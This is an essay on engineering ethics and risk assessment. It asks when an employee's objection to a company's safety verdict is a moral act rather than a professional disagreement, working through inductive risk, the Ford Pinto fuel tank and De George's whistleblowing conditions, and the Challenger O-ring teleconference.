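# Objecting to a company's risk assessment: moral act or difference of professional opinion

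## What a risk assessment contains and how an objection to it can be read

Companies that build cars, aircraft, reactors or AI systems usually assess beforehand how much harm a product might do. A risk assessment contains estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a verdict on whether the risk is acceptable. The company's own employees are often the people best placed to doubt it. Some only write a memo, while others refuse to sign, go to a regulator or a newspaper, or resign. Whether such an objection is a moral act or only a disagreement between competent people depends on which part of the assessment the employee disputes and what the employee does about it.

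Suppose a company makes gas heaters for homes. Its safety team estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a heater's shut-off valve will fail and kill someone during the heater's working life. The company calls that risk acceptable and plans to sell 50,000 heaters. One of its engineers objects. She might think the true figure is closer to 1 in 1,000. She might accept the estimate but think nobody should sell a heater that dangerous. Or she might accept both the estimate and the decision to sell, but think families should see the number before they buy. Her managers could easily interpret all three objections as the same complaint.

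### The parts of an assessment

The risk estimate combines a probability, 1 in 10,000, with a severity, one death. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for rating hazards in military equipment, defines risk the same way. Multiplying the probability by the severity gives the expected harm, which is five deaths for 50,000 heaters. At the engineer's probability of 1 in 1,000, it is fifty.

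Some disagreements over a risk assessment come from the word "risk" itself. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists five common technical meanings. Engineers mostly use the word for a probability or for expected harm, which is the standard sense in professional risk analysis. A manager who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and an engineer who puts it at five deaths may agree on every fact and only be using the word differently.

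An objection to the probability looks like a difference of professional opinion, a disagreement between competent people about a technical judgment within their field. Evidence can test the probability directly, though often only weakly. Suppose the company runs 1,000 valves through a simulated lifetime and none fails. That result had about a 90% chance if the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and about a 37% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. It favours the company's estimate over the engineer's by roughly five to two, so the engineer still has a respectable case.

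Severity depends partly on facts and partly on what people care about. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, consequences for something that humans value. Somebody has to decide which consequences count, for instance whether the heater assessment includes long illness as well as death. Coarse categories can also hide a dispute about severity. In the Department of Defense scheme, any hazard that could cause a death is "Catastrophic", the top category, whether it would kill one person or a household of five. If the engineer showed that a failed valve poisons everyone asleep in the house, the category would stay the same even though the expected harm would be several times higher.

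The third part of an assessment is its method, or how the safety team reached its figures. NASA's risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, represent a risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence. Many objections to method are about a missing scenario, such as an installer blocking the vent. Hansson points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that for an outsider the chance of expert error may be the dominant part of the risk. Suppose, for example, there is a 5% chance that the heater team overlooked something important, and that the true rate is 1 in 100 if they did. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, and about five-sixths of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Method can raise ethical questions too. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, gives the example of discounting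 the future, a technique that gives less weight to later harms, so using it means taking a position on the rights of future generations.

The next part is the risk threshold, the level of risk above which an activity is not to go ahead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the same order for AI, in which developers estimate severity and likelihood and then check whether the risk crosses a threshold that demands action. Valve testing cannot show that 1 in 10,000 is low enough. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under that definition, calling a risk acceptable is a decision, and an employee who rejects the verdict disputes that decision without contradicting any measurement. The heater would probably rate as Catastrophic and "Remote" on the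 Department's matrix, which makes the risk "Serious", the second-highest of four levels. NASA also requires that the case for accepting a safety risk include a finding that everything practical has been done to reduce it. If a second valve costs very little, the engineer can therefore call even a small risk unacceptable.

Finally, an objection can concern who has the authority to accept the risk for other people, even when everyone agrees on the numbers. When a NASA decision puts people in danger, an official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots must formally consent on their behalf, and so must their supervisors. The agency's Administrator consents for the general public. Heater buyers have nobody to consent for them. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that people tend not to choose societal risks, such as those from a liquefied gas plant, and that this makes such risks more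 ethically controversial than the ones people take with their own diets.

NASA has built these distinctions into its procedure. Officials called Technical Authorities must concur separately that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If one of them declines to concur on any of these points, the decision goes up to the next level of management through a formal dissent process. The heater engineer has no such procedure to follow, so she has to work out for herself which of the three points she objects to.

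### Three senses of "moral act"

People who call an objection a moral act may mean any of three things. They may mean that it has moral content, in that it is partly about harm to others, fairness, honesty or consent. They may mean that objecting is morally permitted, or that it is morally required, so that keeping quiet would be wrong.

The engineer's email about the failure rate, unlike an email about how fast the paint fades, has moral content, because lives depend on the number and she is writing for that reason. But the colleague who defends 1 in 10,000 is thinking about the same lives, and if the company needlessly scraps a safe heater, some families may go on using older and worse ones. So both emails have moral content, though at most one of the two figures is right.

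The engineer is morally permitted to send the test files to a newspaper only if she has evidence and a reason why quieter routes would not do, because sending them may break a promise of confidentiality and damage colleagues who acted honestly. Showing that she is required to send them takes stronger grounds than showing that she is permitted to. The philosopher Richard De George, writing about the Ford Pinto, drew up a well-known set of conditions for telling a permitted disclosure from a required one. Whatever is required is also permitted, but the reverse is often untrue. For example, an engineer with a family to support may be free either to resign or to stay.

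An objection can be both a difference of professional opinion and a moral act, in the sense of having moral content. The distinction matters when someone claims that the objection permits or requires a drastic step. An honest dispute about a failure rate seldom supports that claim by itself, since the other side may be right. The claim is stronger if the company hides the dispute from the people who have to decide or from the people at risk.

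### The forms an objection takes

Someone who objects internally tells colleagues, managers or the board that the assessment is wrong. This reaches the people who can change the design without breaching confidentiality, but it depends on them listening. A NASA Technical Authority's nonconcurrence is also an internal objection, but a procedure requires a more senior manager to look at it.

Refusal means declining to do or sign off particular work while staying in the job. The engineer might decline to certify the valve and go on designing other things. Her refusal may keep the heater off the market if only her signature will do. If a colleague signs instead, the heater goes on sale as planned and she has changed only her own part in it. That can still matter morally, because people who contribute to a wrong through their work can share responsibility for it, which is called complicity.

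Disclosure, or whistleblowing, means taking the concern to a regulator, an outside expert, the press or the public. It can reach people the company would never have consulted, including the buyers. It can also do more damage, and the engineer cannot easily take it back if her figure turns out to be wrong. Going to a regulator who can order more tests is a much smaller step than going to a newspaper, though both are disclosure.

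Resignation ends the employee's contribution and usually her access to information. If she leaves without saying why, managers may learn nothing from it. If she publishes her reasons, the disclosure needs its own justification, because someone may have good grounds to leave a company over a risk without having the evidence to accuse it in public.

### Whether a technical verdict already contains a value judgment

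The sorting so far assumes that probability is a technical matter and the threshold a moral one. Philosophers of science have disputed that division for more than seventy years in debates about inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the argument its classic form. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious, in ethical terms, a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, and any sensible person would demand more evidence before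 accepting the one about the drug.

If Rudner is right, a safety team that writes "the valve is sound" has made a value judgment, even if nobody mentioned values. The engineer may agree with her colleagues about every test result and still think they stopped testing too early for a device that can kill. Her objection then concerns ethics as well as engineering. Her standard is not necessarily better than theirs, since her own "not yet" involves the same kind of value judgment.

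Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give it to children, and a vet whether to give it to pet monkeys. Scientists can't serve both by accepting that the batch is free of live virus, because the consequences of a mistake are so different.

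The vet and the physician can agree on the probability that the batch is clean and still rightly make opposite decisions. In an invented example, the tests make that probability 99%, a successful inoculation counts as +1 for child or monkey, an infected monkey as −10 and an infected child as −1,000. The vet's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89, so the vet should go ahead. The physician's is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −9, so the physician should not.

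On Jeffrey's view, the heater engineer's professional standing covers only the figure of 1 in 10,000. When she adds that the figure is too high, she speaks as one citizen among many. The safety team likewise has no professional standing to call it "acceptable". This division of labour works only if the probability reaches whoever is to decide, because a family that never sees the number cannot weigh it against a warm house.

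Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that a probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, which requires a further decision about whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he admitted that the view does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. The difficulty is hard to avoid in a company. Somebody decided that the valve data were good enough to print "1 in 10,000", and everyone who works from the assessment now uses that figure.

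The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), makes a different reply to Jeffrey. She argues that the possibility of error, and with it the need to weigh the consequences, arises long before anyone states a conclusion: in the choice of method, in the classification of evidence and in its interpretation. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined their livers. Pathologists later read the same slides twice more, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. Douglas gives these totals for female rats with liver tumours:

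| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (controls) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, the count ranges from 9 to 27. Subtracting the control rates removes some of that difference, because a pathologist who calls more borderline growths tumours will do so among the controls too. The remaining excess is about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. The effect at that dose was statistically significant in all three readings, so they all show harm, though they give different estimates of how dangerous dioxin is. The paper industry requested the 1990 reading, which produced the lowest count. That is a reason for suspicion but does not prove bias, because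 the 1990 panel used a newer classification of liver abnormalities. Even with that classification, the panel's seven members disagreed and settled the slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the re-evaluation.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which tends to harm public health. One who calls them all tumours will raise false alarms, which tends to harm industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would have helped, but at the two higher doses the slides also showed liver damage that revealed the dose. The regulator sees only the final count and cannot weigh the judgments behind it, so Douglas thinks scientists must weigh the consequences of error themselves. She thinks they have no need to do so where there is almost no uncertainty or where an error would affect nobody outside the research, and that wanting a result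 to be true is never evidence for it.

Jeffrey could fairly reply that the analysts should publish all three readings and let the regulator choose. That would work for one famous set of slides, but a real assessment contains hundreds of such judgments, and most of them can't be seen in the final figure. Jeffrey's division of labour seems worth aiming for, but doubtful as a description of how analysts arrive at their numbers. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments. She grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's own argument, but defends his conclusion on pragmatic grounds.

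Douglas's argument suggests that the engineer could ask which way the borderline calls went. Suppose twelve test valves stuck and the team blamed a faulty test rig every time. Each call may be defensible, but together they mean that the 1 in 10,000 figure is already weighted towards selling the heater over protecting the buyer. She can say so without calling anyone incompetent or dishonest, though she should expect the same question about her own figure of 1 in 1,000.

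The argument also bears on the burden of proof, the rule that settles which side must make its case. Hansson notes that in science the burden falls on whoever claims that a new effect exists, because so many people rely on a shared body of well-tested beliefs. He thinks it would be irrational to apply that rule unchanged to decisions about danger. A man who has checked a revolver and found it empty may say that he knows it is unloaded, and still object when someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Similarly, "You have not proved that the valve is dangerous" may be a fair comment on a journal article but a poor reason for selling the heater.

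### Questions to put to any case

It matters which part of the assessment the employee disputed, because objectors often dispute the probability and the threshold together, and they may have a strong case on one and a weak case on the other. It also matters whether the company answered the objection she made. For example, a manager who responds to a complaint about consent with more test data has not answered it.

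An objection may concern who bore the risk and whether they agreed to it. An astronaut, an airline passenger and a person living near a reactor differ widely in how much they know about the danger and how much chance they have to decline it. People agree only to the risk they know about, so someone who accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm has not accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting the people concerned into those who face the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The heater company both decides and profits, while other people face the risk of gas in their homes. Its estimate may still be right, but this combination is a reason to want someone else to check it.

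Whether an objection was well founded depends on the evidence available at the time, not on what happened afterward. If a launch has a 1 in 20 chance of killing the crew, an engineer who objected beforehand was right about the risk even if the crew comes home safely. A disaster also does not show that the person who predicted it had good grounds.

Finally, an objection can be assessed by how much it changes the expected harm, compared with what would happen otherwise. Suppose the engineer's memo has a one in ten chance of getting the company to fit a second valve that would prevent all the deaths. The memo then saves half a life in expectation on the company's estimate, and five on hers. If a colleague was going to raise the same fault a week later with the same result, her memo saves almost nobody, however good her reasons for writing it.

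## The Ford Pinto and the first conditions for speaking out

### What Ford's engineers knew

The Ford Pinto went on sale in the United States in September 1970. Ford wanted the car to weigh at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. Its styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of "crush space" to absorb a blow from behind. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and it caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld the verdict against Ford and set out what the company had known. Because the plaintiffs had won at trial, the judges resolved every conflict in the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so the court's account is about as unfavourable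 to Ford as the evidence allows.

Ford crash-tested Pinto prototypes against a proposed federal standard that would have required a car to survive a 20 mph impact without significant fuel spillage. When a barrier struck the prototypes from behind at 21 mph, they leaked more than the proposal allowed. According to O'Reilly's *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, a standard Pinto went backwards into a concrete wall at the same speed a few months after the launch. The engineer H. P. Snider wrote in a report marked "confidential" that the filler pipe had come out of the tank and that fuel had also leaked through a puncture. The proposed standard was not yet law, so the Pinto broke no federal rule on rear impacts.

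Ford also tested a Pinto with two reinforcing beams, and it passed at 20 mph. The court listed individual fixes that cost between $1.80 and $9.95 a car, and a $15.30 package that would have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's.

Engineers signed off on their components to their supervisors, who signed off to their own supervisors, and so on up to Lee Iacocca, the executive vice president who had conceived the Pinto. The crash results went up the same chain. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top managers knew the tank could rupture at low speed and that the fixes were cheap, but went ahead anyway to save money. He also recalled conversations, the first in late 1968 or early 1969, in which two senior engineers worried about the fuel system and complained that management would not change the design if doing so cost money.

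On this evidence, engineers and managers had the same crash test results and agreed about what the tank would do, but disagreed about whether a $2,000 car that leaks fuel in a 21 mph crash is safe enough to sell.

### The Grush and Saunby memo

The best-known document in the Pinto story is a cost-benefit memo by two Ford analysts, Grush and Saunby. The magazine Mother Jones, in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), printed its figures, which come to this:

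| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the fix** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The memo concerns fuel leakage when vehicles roll over, not the Pinto's rear tank, and the 12.5 million vehicles are cars and light trucks from every manufacturer selling in the United States. The law professor Gary Schwartz made this point in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), which the legal blog Overlawyered summarises. According to Wikipedia, Ford produced the analysis in 1973 to argue against a stricter federal rule, and took its values for deaths and injuries from figures the National Highway Traffic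 Safety Administration had calculated the year before. The table has no entry for lawsuits, although the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, still describes a Ford study which suggested that paying liability for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the tank. By 1973 the Pinto had also been on sale for more than two years, so the memo can't explain why Ford built it as it did. The memo is still a useful example of a risk assessment, because anyone can redo the sums.

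The figures imply that a vehicle without the fix has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of killing someone in a rollover fire. Removing that danger is worth $3.96 per vehicle at the memo's prices, against a cost of $11. The fix would pass if it cost less than $4, or if there were about 2.8 times as many casualties, which means roughly 500 deaths and 500 serious injuries. It would also pass, with the casualties unchanged, if a life were worth about $690,000:

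($137.5 million − $12.1 million − $1.5 million) ÷ 180 ≈ $689,000.

An engineer who thinks the true number of deaths is nearer 500 has a factual dispute with Grush and Saunby. Accident records are relevant but may not be enough to settle it. The federal database of fatal accidents, which dates from 1975, does not separate people who died of burns from people who died of the impact in the same crash, as Danley notes in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). Competent analysts could count differently, and the engineer might be wrong.

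An engineer who accepts the estimate of 180 deaths but values each life at $690,000 has a moral disagreement with Ford, and accident records can't show that she is wrong. Her figure is easier to judge from the buyer's side. Anyone who would pay $11 to avoid a 1 in 69,000 chance of burning to death and an equal chance of serious burns is valuing a life at about $690,000 or more, but nobody asked the buyers whether they would.

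She might also object to pricing lives at all. Utilitarians have a serious reply, that money spent on one danger is unavailable for another. If guard rails save a life for every $200,000, then $137.5 million would save 687 people on the roads and only 180 through the fuel-system fix. But the money Ford wanted to save would have stayed with manufacturers and buyers, at $11 per vehicle, instead of going to guard rails, and saving other people $11 each does nothing for the person who burns. Better crash data would not change either side's position.

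### De George's case for leaving the decision to managers

Richard De George discussed the Pinto case in *The Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), after an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto fire. He thought writers on engineering ethics were creating a myth of the engineer as moral hero. His essay is the strongest statement of the view that an objection like the Ford engineers' is a professional opinion that managers may overrule after hearing it.

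De George thinks engineers who believe a tank is unsafe have a duty to tell their superiors, because they know how it behaves in a crash. But how safe a $2,000 car ought to be depends on what buyers will pay for and what the law demands. Engineers have no special knowledge of that, and companies do not usually employ them to decide it. So, in his view, an engineer who has reported the danger need not insist that management accept the engineer's own standard of safety.

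Much of this argument is persuasive. Thousands of people work on a car, and some of them will always want it to be safer than the company does. If each had a duty to fight until the company adopted their safety threshold, the most cautious person would set the threshold, and the public might end up with cars that few could afford.

But if engineers have no expertise in what risk is acceptable, neither do vice presidents. Their authority to decide for the company does not entitle them to accept a danger on behalf of people who have never heard of it. Jeffrey's division of labour, in which experts supply probabilities and others decide, has the same weakness here. The crash results went no further than Iacocca, and the people who would sit in front of the tank knew nothing about them. That is a reason for someone to tell the buyers or the regulator, though it doesn't mean that engineers should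 decide what risk is acceptable.

De George also sets a limit on what managers may decide. He says the state of the art in engineering is a floor below which no manufacturer should ethically go, and engineers are well placed to say where that floor is. The court found that the Pinto had far less crush space than any other American car. Danley reports that the Chevrolet Vega, a direct rival, passed fuel-system crash tests that the Pinto failed. But a prosecution witness in the Indiana trial conceded that the Pinto's bumper was about the same as those on the Vega and two other small cars, and called them all bad. A Ford engineer could have made a respectable case, on engineering grounds, that the Pinto was below the floor.

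A later reply, *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a relevant position. By that reasoning, a cost analyst at Ford who read the crash reports would have had as much of a duty to speak out as the engineer who ran the tests.

### The five conditions, applied to a Ford engineer

De George accepts that engineers may sometimes go public, and may sometimes have to. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule. Disclosure is permitted if:

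1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the engineers have made their concerns known to their superiors;
3. getting no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

It becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company's policy is wrong;
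5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George calls the first three conditions a "rule of thumb" and says engineers may speak out *if* they are met, which leaves open that engineers might sometimes speak out without meeting them. He says the last two *have to* be met before engineers have a duty to speak out.

An engineer on Ford's crash-test staff in early 1971 who had a report like Snider's could foresee that some people would burn, but not how many. By May 1978 the regulator had counted 38 fire crashes and 26 fire deaths, according to the Center for Auto Safety. Whether that is "considerable" depends on the comparison. Danley cites Schwartz's finding that the Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. For deaths in rear-end crashes with fire between 1975 and 1980, a Ford analysis put the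 Pinto's rate about 22% above that of other small cars, though Schwartz warned against drawing much from it, partly because the comparison group included the rear-engined Volkswagen Beetle. The Pinto was therefore a fairly ordinary small car that may have been somewhat worse than its rivals when hit from behind. For the engineer, though, the more useful comparison is with the same Pinto fitted with $15.30 of extra parts. Deaths that so little money would prevent seem enough to meet the first condition.

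It is not clear that the second condition was met. The test results reached management, but forwarding a result is not the same as objecting. In one version of the conditions, from TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, the employee must make clear both the threat and the objection. Ford's chassis and vehicle engineers came close to doing this when they requested two crash tests specifically to show that the tank should go over the axle. The two senior men whom Copp remembered took their complaints to him, and he already agreed with them.

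The third condition is not met. The court's statement of facts mentions no engineer who went to the board, and anyone who did would have been going over Iacocca's head.

On the fourth condition, the crash reports would convince almost anybody that the tank ruptures at 21 mph. But the reports alone would not show that Ford's policy was wrong, because that depends on the threshold for acceptable risk, which no test can measure. Adding the prices of the fixes would bring the reports much closer to showing that the policy was wrong.

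The fifth condition also fails, at least in 1971, because an engineer then could hardly have had strong evidence that publicity would work. It later worked where a petition had not. The Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA over the Pinto in 1974, citing three deaths and four serious injuries, but the petition languished until 1977. That year Mother Jones published its article on the tank, and in June 1978 Ford recalled 1.4 million Pintos and Bobcats, a sister model. Ford wrote that it did so "despite our disagreement" with the regulator, in a letter included in NHTSA's *DP09005 & PE10031 Jeep Grand Cherokee* file (2011).

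On De George's conditions, the engineer had no duty to go public, and he should have tried the board first. Copp later told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the Mother Jones story. If so, he helped bring about a recall without first having the proof of success that the fifth condition requires. Taken literally, that condition would free nearly everyone who is first to raise an alarm from any duty to do so. De George seems to have softened it by 1990. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a set of teaching materials, paraphrases his later version as requiring only a reasonable chance of success. A one in five chance of preventing 26 deaths fails the 1981 wording but would save about five lives in expectation, and an engineer ought to take that seriously.

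### Time and proof

Exhausting the internal channels takes time, and other people may be harmed in the meantime. The 1978 recall covered six model years, or about 19,000 cars a month. An engineer who spent six months taking his objection up to the board would have seen roughly 117,000 more Pintos leave the factory. At the regulator's count of 26 deaths for 1.4 million cars, about two people would have burned to death in those cars by 1978. The same delay before the launch would have caused no deaths, so the objection is weak in the case of the engineers who were complaining in 1969.

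TU Delft's version requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and to the employee herself. This is more sensible than De George's original rule, but it leaves the employee to judge the urgency from her own estimate of the risk. If she thinks the risk is ten times higher than it is, she will feel entitled to skip steps she had plenty of time to take.

The demand for documented proof raises a different problem, because crash reports can prove that a tank breaks, but the risk also depends on how often cars get hit from behind, how often the fuel ignites and whether people get out in time. Suppose rear-end fires kill an average of two people a year in a million ordinary small cars and four in a million Pintos. After one year, the engineer has four deaths to show an impartial observer. A million ordinary cars would have four or more deaths in about one year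 out of seven by chance alone, so the observer could reasonably remain unconvinced even though the Pinto is twice as dangerous. Expected crashes across an aircraft fleet, as in the Boeing 737 MAX case, are just as hard to document in advance.

If the fourth condition requires proof of the probability itself, it will rarely be met for an uncommon harm until people have died. A fairer condition would require evidence that makes the danger too likely to ignore, and evidence that the company has given no good answer. The Ford engineer could have met that standard in 1971, and it is closer to how people treat unproven dangers elsewhere, as in Hansson's revolver example.

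### Loyalty, and what disclosure costs

De George's conditions for permission presuppose that going public is wrong unless something justifies it. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks why it would be even "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against disclosure which stronger reasons can outweigh. One answer is loyalty. Ford trusted its engineers with its test results, and colleagues speak frankly in design reviews because they expect nobody to repeat what they say outside. Others see a job as purely an exchange of work for pay, a view that CIO Wiki discusses in its survey of business ethics. On that view, the engineer owes Ford competent work but not the loyalty he owes a friend.

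The transactional view seems roughly right about the company, but he has responsibilities to others too. *Exercise Resources* lists colleagues, subordinates, family and the public. A newspaper story about the tank would hurt people who had signed off parts of the car in good faith, including some who had argued for the fix. So he still needs a reason to disclose, though a well-supported belief that people will burn is a very strong one. Loyalty aside, he also has a reason to go to his superiors first, since they may know something that shows he is wrong.

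It is harder to say whether disclosure can be a duty when it may end a career. None of the five conditions in De George's 1981 version covers what the engineer risks by speaking out. Yet Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes the theory behind them as resting on a duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little personal sacrifice. Disclosure usually requires a larger sacrifice. Boot mentions demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether disclosure is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

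A strict utilitarian would say that saving five lives in expectation outweighs any career. Ordinary morality is less demanding, and CIO Wiki's survey relies on the common rule that people need not make huge sacrifices for others, even when the others have a great deal at stake. Bouville (2008), in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality*, argues that retaliation against whistleblowers is so dreadful that morality has to let people decline to blow the whistle. He also thinks it is inconsistent to call disclosure mandatory and whistleblowers heroes. That conclusion seems hasty, since people call a firefighter who enters a burning house a hero even though the job requires it.

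How much an engineer stands to lose also depends on what the engineer does. Copp's successor in charge of crash testing, a Mr. Kennedy, admitted in the Grimshaw case that the results had gone to his superiors. Few people would call answering truthfully under oath optional, whatever they think about contacting a reporter.

The rule against demanding huge sacrifices fits bystanders best. An engineer who approved the Pinto's fuel system had helped to put the danger on the road, so it is reasonable to ask more of him than of a stranger who found the crash report. Michael Davis built a rival theory of whistleblowing on this kind of complicity, and the Challenger launch is a good test of it.

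## The Challenger launch and the engineers who were overruled

### What the engineers knew about cold

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold, and their managers had overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, questioned the main participants, so the argument is unusually well documented.

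Thiokol built each booster in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the primary ring across its groove to close the gap. The same pressure moved the joint's metal parts, after which the secondary ring might no longer seal. In bench tests, a ring kept contact for the first 170 milliseconds, but Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, had much less confidence in it after that. Cold stiffens the rubber and thickens the grease around it, which slows the primary ring. Boisjoly feared that the primary ring would seal too late for the secondary ring to back it up.

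The forecast for the launch was 26°F. None of the evidence that the two sides argued over came from a temperature that low:

| Evidence | Temperature | Result | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight, January 1985 | 53°F | Worst leak of soot past the primary rings | A single flight |
| Flight, October 1985 | 75°F | Second-worst leak | Boisjoly thought it much milder |
| Ground firing | 36°F | No leak | Staff had filled holes in the joint's putty beforehand |
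| Gas-pressure tests | 30°F | Ring sealed | A test rig, not a real joint |

NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rings spring back.

### The teleconference

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that Thiokol recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a launch rule about joint temperature and that the night before a launch was the wrong time to write one. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme, said he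 could not recommend a launch when his engineers opposed it.

Thiokol then left the call for a break that was meant to last five minutes but lasted thirty. McDonald, its senior representative in Florida, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break.

In Utah, Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could erode three times as much as the worst case so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring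 would be in place if the primary failed. Kilminster read this out at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Reinartz and Mulloy did not tell the officials above them in the launch chain about Thiokol's objections. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had known nothing of them. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch had he known. His claim is plausible, since Hardy had already refused to go against Thiokol, although such a claim is easy to make after an accident.

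Allan McDonald is famous for refusing to sign the launch recommendation, but accounts of this differ. His notes for the Rogers Commission, dated about two weeks after the accident, record that he told Mulloy he would not sign and that the letter "would have to come from the plant". Mulloy said he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster always signed such documents. The Los Angeles Times, in *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, reported that McDonald usually signed the form. In an interview thirty years later, included in his KPBS obituary (2021), McDonald described a choice between the astronauts' lives and his career and family. He may have had both this motive and a procedural one, since his notes indicate that he had insisted from the start that engineering should decide and felt he was in no position to make the assessment himself.

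Kilminster signed instead, so McDonald's refusal changed his own part in the launch but did not stop it. If Lund had kept to his first answer, Kilminster would probably have kept to his, and Hardy had said NASA would then not launch. Lund's "no" would therefore have prevented nearly all of the expected harm. McDonald kept arguing after the decision. He told the NASA managers that he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, ice on the pad and a storm that had driven off the booster recovery ships, and they replied that these were not his problems.

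### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the Commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting best by saying that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, whereas a readiness review normally requires proof that it is safe. Lund described the same reversal. He was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly, but that evening he found himself looking for proof that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. He said he noticed the reversal only days later.

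Changing the burden of proof can reverse a decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a fair reading of the data gave a 1 in 10 chance of losing the shuttle at 26°F. A manager who launches only on good evidence that the chance is below 1 in 100 would wait, but one who delays only on good evidence that the shuttle will probably be lost would launch. Managers at both Thiokol and NASA relied on the phrase "the data are inconclusive", which would justify a delay under the first rule and a launch under the second.

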